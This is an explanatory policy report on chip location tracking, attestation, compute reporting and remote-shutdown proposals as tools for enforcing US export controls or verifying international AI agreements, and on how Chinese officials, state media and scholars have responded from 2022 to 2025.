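# How China sees chip tracking and computing-power checks as ways to verify AI limits

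## How chips are located and computing power is reported

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware that runs it. Developers create an advanced AI system in a training run, which uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Specialists call the computing power this takes "compute" and measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. A government that can find the chips and learn who uses them has some control over the AI that people build with them.

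The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers moved some of the chips there through third countries anyway, and American researchers and legislators responded by proposing ways to track chips after sale. Other proposals, at times from the same researchers, would use nearly the same tools to let rival states confirm that each is keeping to an agreed limit on AI. Chinese officials, state media and scholars have mostly encountered the tools as a way to enforce the US restrictions. Whether they could accept them as a way to verify an agreement depends partly on what the tools reveal, and to whom.

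### Why chips lend themselves to checks

Chips are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief for the UN Scientific Advisory Board by independent scientists whose views are not those of the United Nations, bases the case for checking computing power on five properties. Advanced AI requires computing power, and the amount used in training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. Suppliers can withhold chips, but nobody can withhold a published algorithm. Auditors can measure computing power. Few companies are involved in making the chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

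The checks would also not affect most electronics. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000, according to a figure cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) concede in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that some of the most worrying uses of AI, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need an exceptional amount of compute. O'Gara's group adds that developers are learning to spread one training run over several distant sites, which makes the size of the run harder to determine. Compute checks therefore suit a limit on the biggest training runs much better than a limit on what people do with a finished system.

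The third property on the UN board's list, that suppliers can withhold computing power, causes the political trouble. The board notes that this property makes computing power contested because some countries already control exports of key hardware. The companies that design and make the chips are mostly in the United States and allied countries, so a Chinese official may reasonably read the list as a description of China's dependence on foreign suppliers.

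### Locating a chip by its response time

GPS is unreliable for locating chips because satellite signals often fail to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Researchers prefer to time an exchange of messages between the chip and a landmark server, a server whose location the checker already knows. The server sends the chip a challenge over the network, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. The server then checks the signature, which ties the reply to one particular chip, and records how long the exchange took.

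The time sets a limit on the distance, because no signal travels faster than light. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round trip allows a distance of at most 150 km:

greatest possible distance = ½ × signal speed × round-trip time

The limit is tighter in optical fibre. A draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, IETF (2026), gives the signal speed in fibre as 200,000 km a second, and an engineer interviewed for Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* likewise puts internet pings at about two-thirds of the speed of light. At that speed, each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of at most 100 km. A cautious checker would still use 150 km, which holds for any kind of link.

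Suppose a buyer has declared that a chip is in Singapore, and the chip replies to a server there in 5 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 750 km of the server, or within 500 km if the signal travels entirely through fibre. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a round trip would take more than 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and 26 milliseconds through fibre.

If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the limit becomes 6,000 km, a circle that includes Shenzhen and Beijing but also Singapore itself. The chip may be in the next building, on a congested line. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because a fast reply shows that a chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't show where it is and so can't prove that it was moved. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank,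 said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) that investigators could use the method to sort exported chips into those that very likely stayed put and those that deserve a closer look. They had no way of doing this at the time.

A 5-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would do little to show whether a chip is in China, since the Chinese city of Nanning is only a little over 300 km away. Near a border, the checker needs more servers and faster replies. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the precision of timing methods at between 10 km and 1,000 km, depending on the calculation and the circumstances. In the tests reported in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a chip with many servers nearby could be located to within 79 km,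 and one whose nearest server was farther away to within 298 km.

Whoever runs the servers that check a chip's location learns roughly where the chip is, usually to the level of a country, and that it is switched on. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, who says the check gives no access to the data the chip is processing. In the version closest to use, the servers belong to Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips in question. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software shows which chips a data centre holds and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department.

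*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) sketches another arrangement, in which a secure processor on the chip contacts the landmark, perhaps without identifying itself, and works out the chip's position. It could then issue a signed claim that the chip is in an allowed area without disclosing anything more, even a rough location. Designers can therefore choose who learns what about a chip's location.

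The method has inherent limits. It works only for chips that are running and connected, so it can't locate crated chips in a warehouse or on a ship. It also depends on the servers being honest and located where the checker believes they are. A chip that never replies provides no evidence, though an inspector may draw conclusions from its failure to reply. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

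### Attestation

The timing is useful only if the server can tell which chip replied. Attestation makes this possible, and it has uses well beyond location. At manufacture or first use, a chip receives a pair of matching keys. The private key stays inside the chip, and the public key goes to anyone who may need to check the chip later. When the chip signs a statement with its private key, a checker with the public key can confirm that the statement came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way.

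Besides confirming its identity, a chip can sign a report of the software it is running or how much work it has done. O'Gara's group describes meters inside a chip that count its activity during a training run and sign the total. A developer could then support a claim to have stayed under a limit without handing over the AI system or the data behind it. This may be the most useful of the tools for an agreement between rivals, which would need to establish how much computing each side had done.

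The information goes to whoever the chip's owner or designer allows to request it, and its usefulness depends on trust in both the chip and its manufacturer. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead, a method that re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. The manufacturer installs the keys and vouches for them, so a Chinese buyer of an American chip has to trust an American company's account of what the chip will sign and for whom.

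Attestation is also limited to what the chip measures. A signed total from 1,000 chips gives no information about another 1,000 in an undeclared building.

### Records of who rents computing power

A company can use chips it doesn't own by renting time on them from a cloud provider. If a customer in Hangzhou rents chips in Malaysia, a location check would find nothing wrong. Know-your-customer rules address this by having the provider, or the exporter that sells it chips, collect the customer's legal name, registration, owners, senior managers and intended use, and compare them with official lists of restricted companies.

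A provider can also tally what each customer consumed. Avellar and Grunewald give the sum:

compute (FLOP) = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds × number of chips

For example, 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP) if they ran at half that speed for 100 days. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any system that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so this run would have been a little under half the threshold. Providers already keep the records needed for this calculation, such as billing data and logs of which machines they assigned to whom.

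This tool reveals more about people to outsiders than the others do, because it shows who a customer is, who owns it and how much it computes, first to the provider and then to anyone entitled to the provider's files. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that, under a US rule of November 2026, exporters are expected to keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including whether companies based in China own or control its customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, says the aim is to stop the use of remote computing in third countries to get round restrictions on what it calls "super intelligence" chips and servers (BIS, 2026).

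The UN board's brief outlines a version without a customer blacklist. A developer would notify its own government or an international body before a very large training run, and the cloud provider would confirm that notice before giving the developer access to the machines. This version would use much the same files and calculations as one with a blacklist.

Customer records cover only rented computing, so they miss companies that run their own chips. This is a serious omission for an agreement meant to bind the largest developers. Each provider sees only its own share of a customer's work, and documents can be false. Even an accurate total shows how much computing a customer used but not its purpose.

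### Remote shutdown

Remote shutdown lets an outside party act on the information from the tools described above by disabling a chip or slowing it down after it is sold. Critics call this a kill switch.

A chip can be disabled without anyone sending it a signal. In region locking, a chip stops working when its location cannot be confirmed; IAPS compares this to printer cartridges that work only in printers from the same part of the world. In the scheme that O'Gara's group calls offline licensing, a regulator issues a digital licence that runs out after a set amount of computation, and the owner must then ask for another. The regulator learns little from the request except that the owner has used up the last licence, but it can refuse to renew, which disables the chip as effectively as an off switch. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former physicist, proposed in 2025 that chips without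 a valid export licence should not start up. Reuters reported that this would be harder to build than location checks.

A shutdown mechanism works only on chips that were built with it. If a hospital and a weapons laboratory rent the same chip, disabling it stops the work of both. The mechanism also needs protection against tampering, which the UN board estimates would take years to develop and install on enough of the world's chips.

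Location checks do not need the ability to disable chips remotely. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* makes this point about delay-based tracking. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported chips, states that it does not require a kill switch, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a CAIS Action Fund page campaigning for the bill. The bill had still not become law in mid-November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The research literature separates location checks from remote control less clearly. An IAPS report says its mechanisms would not permit "invasive, unilateral monitoring" but also suggests that regulators could one day lock or throttle chips found in restricted places, so a reader in Beijing could quote it to argue either that the checks are limited or that they could lead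 to remote control.

### Enforcing a control and verifying an agreement

American writers on export controls use the word "verification" more narrowly than diplomats do. Avellar and Grunewald use it to mean finding out, with high confidence, whether someone has violated US export controls. The UN board uses it to mean one party's ability to attest to the actions of another, for purposes that include building confidence between states. Export-control verification is one state's check on goods it sold, while the UN board's kind is a check that all the parties have accepted, on themselves as well as on the others.

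| | Enforcing an export control | Verifying an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The selling state | All the parties |
| Whose chips come under the check | Those sold abroad | Those of every party, including the states that make them |
| Who receives the readings | The selling state's regulator, often through the manufacturer | All the parties, or a body they appoint |
| What a bad reading leads to | Investigation, penalties, an end to sales | Questions, then whatever remedy the agreement provides |
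| What a good reading earns | Continued use of goods already bought | Evidence that the other side is complying too |

The 5-millisecond reply from Singapore could be used for either purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the same ping-based tracking among its methods and describes its precision as relatively low. The differences would be who owns the server, who sees the result, and whether a similar server is timing chips in Texas.

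However, these tools only partly carry over from export control to verifying a limit on training. An export regulator wants to know that a chip is outside China, and a rough location is enough for that. The parties to a training limit would expect chips to be in both China and the United States. They would want to know how many chips are at each declared site, whether there are undeclared sites, and how much training the chips have done. Location helps with counting chips at declared sites but hardly helps with measuring training. Attestation and compute records matter more for verifying a limit, but they are also more intrusive.

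Avellar and Grunewald argue that export enforcement offers a chance to test mechanisms that broader AI agreements could later use. This is sound engineering advice, because a network of servers that works for one purpose will work for another. But it may backfire politically, because the tool's first use to cut off Chinese companies would affect any later negotiation.

It is also not clear that everyone who writes about agreements expects China to be a party. O'Gara's group wants access to large-scale computing to depend on rules "agreed by democratic nations". They also foresee international agreements that would restrict advanced hardware to those who follow responsible standards. Such agreements would combine verification with denial, and access would be limited to a group of states instead of being controlled by a single one. But they also argue that regulators would have less reason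 to keep chips out of rival countries if they could be confident of how the chips were being used, though that confidence would have to be extremely high.

The UN board thinks that under an agreement between rivals, several states would have to audit the hardware and software together before any of them could trust that there were no secret back doors. Sensitive work might have to move to neutral data centres that the parties build and guard jointly. The experts the board consulted disagreed widely on whether checks built into chips could satisfy states. Optimists estimated that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimists thought it impossible.

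### Who speaks for Beijing

Chinese reactions to these tools come from bodies with very different levels of authority, but foreign reports often attribute them all to "China". The Communist Party's leadership sets policy, and the ministries announce it and carry it out in their own fields.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the government's official position at press briefings on most working days. Its spokespeople keep to approved language, so their statements are authoritative but usually general. Their reply to a question about an American bill may be one stock sentence of opposition, which reveals little about how closely the ministry has studied the bill. The ministry also conducts arms-control diplomacy, and a Chinese offer to accept checks under an agreement would most likely come through it.

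The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) is China's counterpart to BIS. It responds to American export controls, usually within days, and administers China's own, including those on critical minerals. It speaks officially on trade and treats chip tracking as a trade measure, so it is unlikely to have a view on AI treaties.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data security. It is both a state agency and a Party office, and it shares its staff with the office of a Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Its notices are acts of government. It can summon a company to explain itself, and its 2023 review of the American memory-chip maker Micron ended with a ban on the firm's products in critical infrastructure. When the CAC raises a security concern about a chip, Chinese buyers treat it as an instruction even if no ban follows.

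The Ministry of State Security is China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. Since 2023 it has warned citizens about foreign spying through a public account on WeChat, the country's main messaging application. These official posts show what the security services want the public to fear, but they are poor evidence of what the government would concede in talks.

State media vary more as guides to official policy. *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, and Xinhua is the state news agency. A *People's Daily* commentary under one of the pen names reserved for foreign affairs comes close to a policy statement. *Global Times*, a tabloid from the same publishing group, is more strident and less reliable as a guide. Social media accounts linked to the state broadcaster CCTV fall between the two newspapers. All of these outlets work within limits set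 by the Party's propaganda authorities, so officials at least tolerate any attack on American chips that they publish.

Scholars can discuss details most freely but have the least power to commit anyone. Some work in institutes attached to the state, such as the industry ministry's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which has long-standing ties to the Ministry of State Security. Others hold posts at Tsinghua University in Beijing or Fudan University in Shanghai, and some of them advise ministries or are retired officials who meet American counterparts in unofficial talks. A proposal from one of these scholars shows that the idea is open to discussion in China, but outsiders can seldom tell whether a ministry has read it or would sign it.

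## Beijing's first position on compute controls, October 2022 to January 2025

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. No government had yet offered Beijing an AI agreement that such chips could help verify, so Chinese officials first encountered the governance of computing power as an export restriction.

### The chip controls and the first replies

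The US Commerce Department issued two rules, summarised in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The first required a licence to supply China with the most powerful chips, computers containing them, or parts for supercomputers, including some goods made outside the United States. It also covered chipmaking equipment, and BIS would normally refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (a label for how fine the circuitry is). The second rule dealt with foreign companies whose governments prevented BIS from checking them.

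Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said he wanted to keep sensitive technology from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". Another official, Thea Rozman Kendler, pointed to China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and said that Beijing was using its supercomputers for surveillance and military modernisation. Neither named a limit on AI that China could accept in return for access to chips.

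Americans disagreed about how far the controls were meant to go. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a policy of "strangling with an intent to kill" aimed at large parts of China's technology industry. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, the consultant Paul Triolo notes that US officials spoke of keeping as large a lead over China as possible. He also cites Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, who says the controls were not designed to preserve American dominance. American supporters of the controls described them in much the same way as critics like Triolo, so Chinese officials didn't need to rely on the critics.

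The October package also contained a form of verification. In end-use checks, BIS officials visit foreign buyers to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer says they are and serve the declared purpose. They can do this in China only with the Chinese government's permission. BIS puts companies it cannot check on its Unverified List, which slows trade with them. Under the new policy, a company would go on that list if its government did not allow a requested check within 60 days. After another 60 days, BIS could start moving it to the Entity List, the department's main blacklist. A Chinese company could therefore lose access to American goods because its own government had not allowed a check.

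Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded the next day by accusing Washington of abusing export controls to protect its "sci-tech hegemony" (transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2022*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022). She said the measures would also harm American companies and could not hold back China's development. She did not discuss AI risks or whether the chips had military uses.

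BIS had just added 31 Chinese entities to the Unverified List and removed nine that had met its requirements. *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls* (Liu, 2022), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reported MOFCOM's reply. MOFCOM condemned the additions and the chip controls together but welcomed the nine removals. It credited the removals to "joint efforts" by the two sides and said they showed that the two countries could find solutions that benefited companies in both.

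MOFCOM's praise is modest evidence that Beijing could distinguish checks on companies from refusals to supply them. BIS normally removes a company from the Unverified List once it is satisfied about the company's identity and its use of the goods, so MOFCOM was praising the result of an American verification process. Chinese officials had a say in how that process ran, and the companies benefited from going through it. However, the evidence covers ordinary trade by nine entities, so it is little basis for predicting whether Beijing would let inspectors into an AI data centre.

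Chinese industry mainly asked for consultation. The China Semiconductor Industry Association's *中国半导体行业协会对美国商务部两项新的出口管制规定的声明* (2022), a statement on the two rules, criticised Washington for using national security to justify discriminatory trade policy. The association wanted the United States to return to two existing forums, the World Semiconductor Council and a regular meeting of governments on semiconductors, and seek consensus there.

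### The Global AI Governance Initiative

BIS tightened the controls on 17 October 2023. Nvidia had redesigned its chips to fall within the 2022 limits, and Triolo describes how officials decided that the redesigned chips were also too powerful and changed the limits. This was sensible if the aim was to keep computing power out of China. It also meant that Chinese buyers could not count on continued access to chips that met the American limits.

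MOFCOM objected the following day. Business Today's *China Accuses US of Abusing Export Control on Semiconductors* (2023) quotes its complaint that the United States was "overstretching the concept of national security" and engaging in unilateral bullying. Xinhua's *Beijing opposes US curbs on semiconductors to China* (2023) reports that China wanted the controls removed and a more predictable trade environment.

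On the same day, 18 October, Xi Jinping announced China's proposal for governing AI. Global Times contrasted it with the new American restrictions. The full text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), never mentions chips or computing power, but one passage plainly concerns them. In it, China says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

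Both halves of that last phrase describe the American position. The United States and its allies hold a near-monopoly on the best chips and the machines that make them, and the export controls are a coercive measure that one state imposed alone. A limit that several states negotiated and applied to themselves would not be unilateral, but an agreement among rich countries to restrict everyone else's computing power would still create an exclusive group, which China also opposed.

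Elsewhere in the text, China supports risk-based testing, human control of AI, and AI technologies "that can be reviewed, monitored, and traced". It also supports discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. But it makes the organisations that develop AI responsible for traceability and does not say who would do the reviewing. Chinese regulators could therefore fulfil the passage on review and tracing without any foreign inspection.

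Two other clauses of the Initiative would matter to anyone proposing to monitor chips abroad. Under one, suppliers of AI products and services must respect the sovereignty of the countries they supply and obey their laws. The other opposes the illegal collection of personal information. China wrote these clauses about AI systems, and they don't obviously cover a chip that reports its location, but a Chinese lawyer could have used them as a starting point for objecting to one.

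China later had the Initiative circulated as a United Nations document. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* argues that Beijing adopted the safety language of British and American proposals while using the Initiative to protect its access to AI and its sovereignty. The text supports both safety and these national interests, which do not conflict as long as oversight is domestic or the rules apply equally to everyone.

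### American proposals for governance built into chips

The American idea of controlling goods through their own hardware is older than the AI controls. In 2021 CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* examined how software and hardware could track exported items and restrict them to authorised users. The US government first asked industry for AI chips that could limit their own use in the October 2023 rule, which MOFCOM called bullying. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, quotes the passage in which BIS asked for "hardware-based technical solutions" that would limit the training of large AI models with dangerous capabilities. Chips with such features might then be exempt from the controls.

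Two substantial answers came in January 2024. Chinese critics later cited this literature, so it matters what purpose the researchers gave for their proposals.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, calls export enforcement an "especially promising near-term application" and lists the enforcement of international agreements among "later applications". Its design puts a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip was running approved, up-to-date software and, where required, held a current operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working.

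The report argues that checks on chip use need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. Users would prove the size of their training runs through attestation, which would be useful under a treaty. The report also suggests that Washington might ease its presumption against selling to lower-risk customers in China if firms built secure enough chips. A Chinese reader could therefore have seen the report as an offer of more access to chips in return for checks on their use.

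The paper also contained much to alarm a reader in Beijing. It treats exports to China as one of the most hostile settings the technology would face and recommends extensive testing before anyone relied on it there. It lists Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as governments to consult, and Britain and the European Union as partners for cooperation on AI governance, while China appears as the place where the mechanism has to survive attack. Under the paper's proposal, once the features were compulsory, Washington "need not" use them immediately and could respond quickly to later developments. That flexibility would help the government holding the licence keys, but a buyer would have to accept a chip whose restrictions could change after the sale.

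RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published its working paper ten days later. The paper's subtitle refers to technical solutions for exempting items from two export-control categories, those for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, which is almost exactly what BIS had asked for. According to the abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper considers the "export control–related policy objectives" the mechanisms could support, the attacks they might face and possible defences. The abstract mentions American goals for governing AI but not international agreements.

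Other designs mixed AI safety with export enforcement. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes how a firmware update could add offline licensing to existing chips. Its abstract opens with the danger of unregulated frontier AI training, but its title refers to export enforcement. The design might work within a year on existing chips that have certain common security features.

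In *Interim Report* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues argued that AI might come to affect international security enough to need international governance, but that it is hard to govern because it is intangible and has so many uses. To make such governance possible, they proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, an early form of the secure-processor design that later researchers developed. Aarne had also worked on the CNAS report in January. The same person could reasonably see one technology as both a way to police smugglers and a foundation for a treaty, but the overlap meant that critics in Beijing could trace a treaty proposal back to the export-control literature through its authors.

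CNAS returned to the subject in December 2024 with the primer that quotes the BIS request. Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri list four things that well-designed mechanisms could do, and the first is to "help detect and deter AI chip smuggling into China". The third covers future international agreements, together with American reporting rules. As an example of location verification, they give confirming that a chip is not in China. They also describe bandwidth bottlenecking, which limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed. A buyer could still run scientific or commercial work on a modest number of chips but could not join thousands of them for a frontier training run. One stated aim is to stop "countries of concern" from using smuggled chips for such runs.

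The paper anticipated some of the objections. It says that it does not advocate "an at-will remote shutdown capability" and that offline licensing "does not imply" one. Issuing a licence could require several governments and companies to agree. The paper also warns against repeating the Clipper chip, a device from the US National Security Agency with a built-in back door that gave officials access to private data. That warning also reminded readers that a US agency had once built the kind of back door Chinese critics would later fear.

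The proposal to require several signatures on a licence is the most useful part of the paper for an agreement between rivals. If China held one of the signing keys and the hardware worked as described, Washington could not issue or withhold licences alone. The paper does not specify which governments would hold the keys, and its policy recommendations are for American agencies.

### Cloud customers

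The October 2023 executive order that set a reporting threshold for American developers also told American cloud providers to report foreign customers' training runs above it, as CNAS notes. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule setting out the details. Providers would have to identify each foreign customer, collecting details such as names, addresses and means of payment, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to report to the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department could restrict or forbid accounts from particular countries or customers.

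The proposal was a promising way to find large training runs, but it was one-sided as a form of verification. Washington would have learned about training by Chinese companies on American clouds and, through its domestic reporting rule, about training by American companies, while Beijing would have learned about neither. Identity checks alone were unlikely to shock Chinese officials, since Chinese cloud providers routinely check their own customers' identities. But under the proposal, the records would go to the US government, which could use them to cut customers off. The Biden administration left office without putting the proposal into force, though BIS returned to remote access in 2026.

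### Chinese scientists and domestic monitoring

Chinese policy in these years treated computing power (算力) mainly as infrastructure to build. In 2022 the government launched a programme to build data-centre hubs and move computing work from the crowded east to the west, where energy is cheaper. In October 2023 the industry ministry and five other bodies set a national target of more than 300 exaFLOPS (300 billion billion operations a second) by 2025. Officials trying to overcome a shortage had little reason to propose limits on chips.

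Some leading Chinese scientists nonetheless saw computing power as a useful measure for overseeing AI. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, met in Beijing and called on governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. In May Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, all of Tsinghua, were co-authors with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton of an article in *Science* on extreme risks from AI. It recommended, among other things, that regulators monitor the development of models and the use of supercomputers. Xue's support is notable because he has also led a government-appointed committee of experts on AI governance.

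These scientists accepted a central premise of compute governance, that the size of a training run is a reasonable sign of which systems need attention. They endorsed each government overseeing the developers on its own territory, which is far less intrusive than letting an American manufacturer query chips in Shanghai. Domestic oversight would still give two governments registers to compare if they later agreed to exchange them, and cloud records or signed compute totals from chips could then support the entries.

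### The Geneva talks

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) gives the Chinese account. Two technology specialists chaired the American side: Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. The Chinese chair, Yang Tao, was a diplomat responsible for relations with Washington as head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. His delegation also included officials from the CAC and the science and industry ministries.

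The American delegation included the Commerce Department, which writes the chip controls. Global Times does not list MOFCOM among the Chinese bodies. The two sides compared their views on AI risks and their measures for managing them, and China said it wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. It also took what the foreign ministry called a firm stance against American "restrictions and suppression" in AI. That wording is broad enough to cover cloud rules as well as chips.

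American officials had told reporters before the talks that they expected no concrete agreement. Afterward, The Diplomat suggested that Washington might allow China more advanced chips if Beijing showed a credible commitment to reducing AI risks, for example by devoting computing power to safety testing. The article does not explain how Washington would confirm that the chips were being used for safety work, which is what metering and attestation are supposed to make possible. It also concedes that Washington might refuse anyway, since American policy had motives besides safety. President Biden announced steep new tariffs on Chinese goods on the day of the talks.

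The United States and China reached one agreement on AI before Biden left office. In November 2024, he and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was a shared principle with no provision for inspections. It showed that Beijing would accept a limit on AI that applied equally to both sides, but not what Beijing would let the other side check.

### The Diffusion rule

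The Biden administration announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely cut off. Most other countries faced national caps, usually of about 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027.

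A company could build beyond a country's cap if BIS approved it as a "validated end user". The company had to meet American standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, report on its chips, and guard against their diversion or use by prohibited customers. A company based in a middle-group country could then acquire up to about 320,000 advanced chips over two years. Large American cloud companies could get a broader approval if they kept most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

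These checks offered a reward, which the 2022 controls had largely lacked. A data centre in the Gulf or Southeast Asia could earn more computing power by accepting inspections and reporting. China was not eligible for the reward, and much of what a data centre had to show was that China was not benefiting from the data centre's chips. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed going further by making location checks, networking limits and offline licences conditions of sale to the middle group, which it calls "Tier 2".

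On the day of the announcement, MOFCOM called the rule another example of stretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls, and said it violated international trade rules. The ministry had said most of this in 2022 and 2023, but it now added that Washington was interfering in normal trade between China and third countries, and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese interests. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

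## The Chip Security Act and the summons of Nvidia, May to November 2025

In May 2025, the Trump administration announced the end of the Diffusion rule and Congress took up chip tracking. Researchers had been proposing location checks for more than a year, and legislators now wanted to require them for every export of advanced chips. Within three months, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to answer questions about its products, citing American tracking proposals.

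### The terms of the bill

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025. His office said in *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America's Adversaries* (2025) that the bill would keep advanced chips from "falling into the hands of adversaries like Communist China". Eight House members from both parties introduced a companion bill a week later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

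The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) covers products in export-control categories 3A090 and 3A001.z for chips, 4A090 and 4A003.z for computers and other products, and any later categories that replace them. These categories are meant for data-centre hardware, but heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025) notes that they would also include a high-end gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090. Nvidia had designed the H20, the weaker chip it sold in China, to stay under the performance limits behind these categories, so it is doubtful that the bill, as introduced, would have applied to the H20, which Chinese regulators later questioned.

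Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require location verification on every covered product before anyone exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. The rule would apply to sales to allies as well as rivals. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, provided it used techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. Manufacturers would probably have to rely on software or firmware to meet the deadline, since major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, according to critics cited in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

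A company with an export licence would also have to tell the head of BIS promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was not at the place named in the licence application or had gone to a different user. The same would apply if someone had tampered with the chip or tried to, for example by faking the location check. The Commerce Department could check the ownership and location of exported chips and keep a register of where each one was and who was using it. The bill would give only the US government access to this register, which would not cover chips that stayed in the United States.

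A second stage worried critics more. Within a year, the Commerce Department would have to study additional mechanisms, including ways to verify what work a chip was doing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Senate bill required it to conduct the study with the Secretary of Defense, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) did not. One purpose of the study was to serve any national security or foreign policy objective that the Secretary of Commerce considered appropriate. The department could then make the mechanisms it chose compulsory within two years of finishing the study. The May text did not mandate a kill switch, but the procedure it set out could lead to one.

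As an incentive, the bill would also have the department recommend each year whether to relax export rules for chips with approved mechanisms, so that more countries could buy them.

When introduced, neither version mentioned kill switches or geofencing, which makes a chip work only inside a permitted area. A draft amendment to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, would add a clause on them. It says that nothing in the Act "shall be construed as directing" the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". CSIS overstates the clause by describing it as a prohibition. Under the clause, the Act would not order the department to require a kill switch, but it would not stop the department from requiring one under some other power.

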